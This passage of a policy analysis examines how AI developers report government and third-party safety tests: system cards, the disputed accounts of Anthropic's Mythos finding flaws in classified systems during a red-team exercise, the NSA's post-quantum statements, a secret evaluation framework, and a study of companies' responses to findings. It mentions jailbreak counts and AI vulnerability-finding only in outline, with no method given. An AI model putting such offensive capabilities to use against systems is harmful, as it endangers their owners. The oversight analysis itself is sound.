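Most directors have no security clearance. Besides the six entries, they need to know which decision depends on the finding. If the company would release the model in March whether or not the finding is right, the board doesn't have to settle whether it is right. If the release date does depend on the finding, the directors should ask for an authorised reviewer before they vote. Some boards will face this soon. According to CNA, the companies that signed the White House Accord aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review their compliance. The minutes should record which claims the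 committee accepted without checking.

Users mainly need to know what will change for them. If a new filter is based on a secret finding, the developer can still explain which harmless requests it might block and how users can complain.

A regulator may have legal power to obtain the evidence. The developer can't hand over a classified report, but it may be able to name the originator and give the report's unclassified title, so the regulator can request the report directly. The developer may need permission to give even these details to a foreign regulator. If it can't mention a finding at all, it should get legal advice before signing any statement that its disclosure is complete.

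The public will mostly read other people's summaries, and a journalist can easily drop a caveat that comes two paragraphs after the result. The developer should therefore put the result and its limits in the same sentence.

All four versions should come from one approved text. Otherwise the public version tends to become more reassuring than the one the board saw.

### Government tests in system cards

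A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. Developers differ in how much they report about government tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 names CAISI and UK AISI as testers and lists subjects they covered, such as biological and nuclear capabilities. OpenAI's July 2025 card for ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer, credits UK AISI with finding seven universal jailbreaks.

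A list of subjects shows that testing took place, but not how the model performed. A count of jailbreaks is more useful because readers can ask whether the company fixed all seven and how long the testers needed to find them. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, it quoted CAISI's praise for the safeguards, which sounds more impressive than a count but is harder to check. Developers could make their reports consistent by including the six entries for each government test.

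### What Mythos did to classified systems

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports a narrower account, which an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press twelve days after the hearing.

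| | Senator Warner | The official |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | "Almost all" classified systems | Highly sensitive and secure systems, with no number given |
| What Mythos did | Broke into them | Identified certain vulnerabilities |
| Time | Hours | Hours to identify them; no time given for exploiting them |
| Basis | What Rudd told him | Unstated |

The official said that finding flaws within hours did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time. This doesn't fully contradict Warner, because Mythos might have exploited some of the flaws later, and the official neither confirmed nor denied "almost all". Warner may have simplified what Rudd told him, or the official may have wanted to calm people down. Outsiders can't tell, since the NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment.

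Even careful retellings can add to what the source said. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) warned that a more dramatic version was spreading faster than the facts. It called the test a red-team exercise, in which an organisation attacks its own defences, and said no one had claimed that any real system had been compromised. But Warner's words, taken literally, are such a claim, even if the agencies had agreed to the attack.

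Neither account mentions how much access Mythos had at the start. Classified networks are normally separate from the public internet, so somebody presumably had to place the model inside them. A foreign hacker would first have to get into those networks.

The Next Web reported that Warner cited the test to argue for mandatory evaluation of frontier models before release. His argument doesn't depend on the stronger version, since a model's ability to find flaws in classified systems within hours is already a good reason to test it.

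If Anthropic had agreed to keep the results secret, it might not have been free to correct a false story about its product. Before a test begins, a developer should therefore negotiate permission to publish a correction such as "The agencies invited this test, and finding a flaw is not the same as exploiting it." This statement would not reveal any weakness in the systems.

### The two encryption statements of 2 December 2026

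On 2 December 2026, the NSA advised certain organisations to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some current encryption. The NSA published a second, calmer statement the same day with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

| | The NSA's own statement | The joint statement |
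|---|---|---|
| Audience | Owners, operators and vendors of national security systems | Industry and the public |
| Threat | The discoveries, alongside concerns about quantum computing, present "a significant threat" | Recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" |
| Advice | Speed up the move immediately | Work together to upgrade "expeditiously" |

National security systems include those that handle intelligence, military command, weapons and classified data, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Most businesses don't run any.

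The two statements are compatible. "Significant" describes how serious a threat is, while "immediate and widespread" describes how soon it will arrive and how many systems it will affect. The joint statement only rules out a threat that is both immediate and widespread. A weakness that attackers could use today against a few systems would fit both statements, and so would one that affects everybody in ten years. The NSA considered the AI discoveries together with quantum computing, so it was not judging the discoveries alone.

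A distant threat can still be urgent for some organisations. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule for this problem. If information must stay secret for x years, switching to new encryption takes y years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in z years, an organisation is already late if:

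x + y > z

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that an executive order signed in June gives US agencies until 2035, or about nine years, to finish replacing their old encryption. Suppose attackers will be able to break that encryption in 14 years (an invented figure). An intelligence agency whose files must stay secret for 25 years is already late, because files it encrypts the old way at the end of the switch must stay secret until 9 + 25 = 34 years from now. If a shop also takes nine years to switch, but its order records matter for only three, it needs the old encryption to last 12 years and so has enough time. Discovering that the encryption will fail in 14 years could therefore justify an urgent warning to the agency and a calm message to the shop.

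This doesn't prove either statement is right. The government reached its joint assessment in consultation with the companies that had made the discoveries. Those companies know the most about the discoveries, but they also have a commercial interest in avoiding panic.

The NSA's technical guidance is a better clue. Matishak and Martin report that it describes no algorithm as broken or weakened and suggests a larger version of RSA, an old and widely used method, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change. An agency that expected RSA to fail soon would probably not recommend it, unless the agency was trying to hide which method was weak.

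### How news reports changed the encryption statements

Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. But his opening sentence said the government had warned that AI is getting closer to breaking the encryption that all modern life depends on. That is broader than what the agencies wrote, which was only that the discoveries affect "some" encryption.

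In its own statement, the NSA described the threat as coming "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing." Matishak and Martin presented that phrase as the three agencies' joint view, so a reader would wrongly conclude that CISA had used the NSA's stronger language.

Several reports also connected the warning to research Anthropic published on 30 November, which described a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic had explained that the attack had no practical consequences for today's security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the NSA cited AI advances "like the Anthropic research". The NSA's press release doesn't name any company. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal story,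 quotes an official as saying that the warning concerned a different discovery. Readers who connected the warning to Anthropic's research might start to distrust the standards the NSA wanted them to adopt.

Companies that knew more added to the confusion. La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, posted, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," and added that he couldn't give all the details yet. Readers learned that there was a secret, but not how many systems it affected or whether Cloudflare had checked what it was told.

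A hint this vague leaves room for rumours. A security executive told Infosecurity Magazine that he thought a rumour about AI cracking a common form of RSA had prompted the NSA's warning. If Prince was free to say more, he could have added whether Cloudflare had reproduced the finding and which customers should act first.

### The dispute over the unpublished testing framework

Readers can judge a claim about a government test more easily if they know the test's rules. They don't know the rules of the classified test under Executive Order 14409. The White House finished the framework by August 2026 but does not appear to have published it, and The Information reported that the White House refused in October to give it to Protect Democracy.

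*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. If that was right, officials probably classified the framework later, since they withheld it in October partly on national security grounds.

A columnist for Semafor made the best case for secrecy. He argued that the framework's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what AI models will soon be able to do, which could help it attack and defend computer systems. A government would want to keep that advantage private. Publishing a threshold would also show foreign rivals what worries the United States, and a developer could tune its model to score just below it.

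These are good reasons to hide the questions and thresholds, but much weaker reasons to hide how long the government may keep a model, who decides its status or what the developer learns afterwards.

The columnist conceded that secret methods would be unacceptable for approving medicines or testing cars. But he thought AI testing was too immature for there to be much to hide, and compared it to aviation in the 1920s. If he is right, publication would probably help, because outside experts could improve the rules. Aviation became safer partly because investigators published what they learned from crashes.

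The main objection is that outsiders cannot hold the government or the companies to account. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

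CBS News also reported that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or reveal whether a company took part. A company could therefore announce a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. If ten companies took the test, five did well and only those five announced it, the public would see only good results.

Critics also think secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right made this argument in a letter asking the White House to publish the framework, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Their reason was that the White House had previewed the framework to a selected group that largely excluded smaller and open-source companies. Forlini's sources, however, said the meeting on 4 August included "a variety of smaller companies" as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta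 and Nvidia. Both accounts could be true if only a few small companies attended.

A company that has read the framework can plan its launch around the review and start getting staff cleared early. This advantage may be modest for now, because the framework is only seven pages long and the White House has reportedly excluded models with publicly available weights. Semafor cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only top-tier American models, so many small developers may not need the rules. But those developers can't read the rules to confirm this, and a large customer might still ask whether their model has "passed".

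The Federation of American Scientists has proposed two changes that would leave the test itself secret. The first would bring in assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, though federal agencies would still make the final decision. These centres are outside organisations that work mainly for the government, already have secure buildings and technical staff, and don't depend on developers for money. Under the second, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get models early, based on what the partners do.

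The assessors could catch a faulty question that the NSA had missed, although the extra step would take time. They would be more independent of the developers than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them, so they might hesitate to embarrass the NSA. Published criteria for trusted partners would be simpler to introduce, and a small infrastructure company could use them to judge whether it had been treated fairly.

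### How companies respond to outside findings

Publishing the framework would not show whether companies repair the problems that testers find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of such repairs. The Belfer Center is a research centre at Harvard. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and narrowed down their findings as follows:

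| Group of findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Bad results for an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Those that met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Those without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

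Companies had publicly documented an adequate response to only 25 of the 179 significant findings, or 14%. To count as adequate, a response had to be a specific measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or a limit on access, that the company explicitly linked to the finding.

Casper and his colleagues concluded only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses. Their study counts a company as not having responded if it fixed a jailbreak without announcing it, or announced the repair without crediting the tester. The study therefore doesn't show that AI companies ignore 86% of safety findings. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings counted as having no response, they would have responded to 102 of the 179, or 57%.

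Governments did not do much better. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The study covers published reports, so it can't show how companies respond to restricted findings. Those responses are probably even harder to see, because a company can't publicly link a repair to a finding that the originator forbids it to mention. A developer that wants credit for a repair could ask for permission to publish one sentence, such as "In October, we added a filter in response to a finding by a government tester."

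The Belfer Center researchers also compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for giving testers access, responding to findings, making and verifying repairs, and following up. When a finding is restricted, the tester could verify the repair by repeating the attack on the new version, then let the developer publish the date and result.
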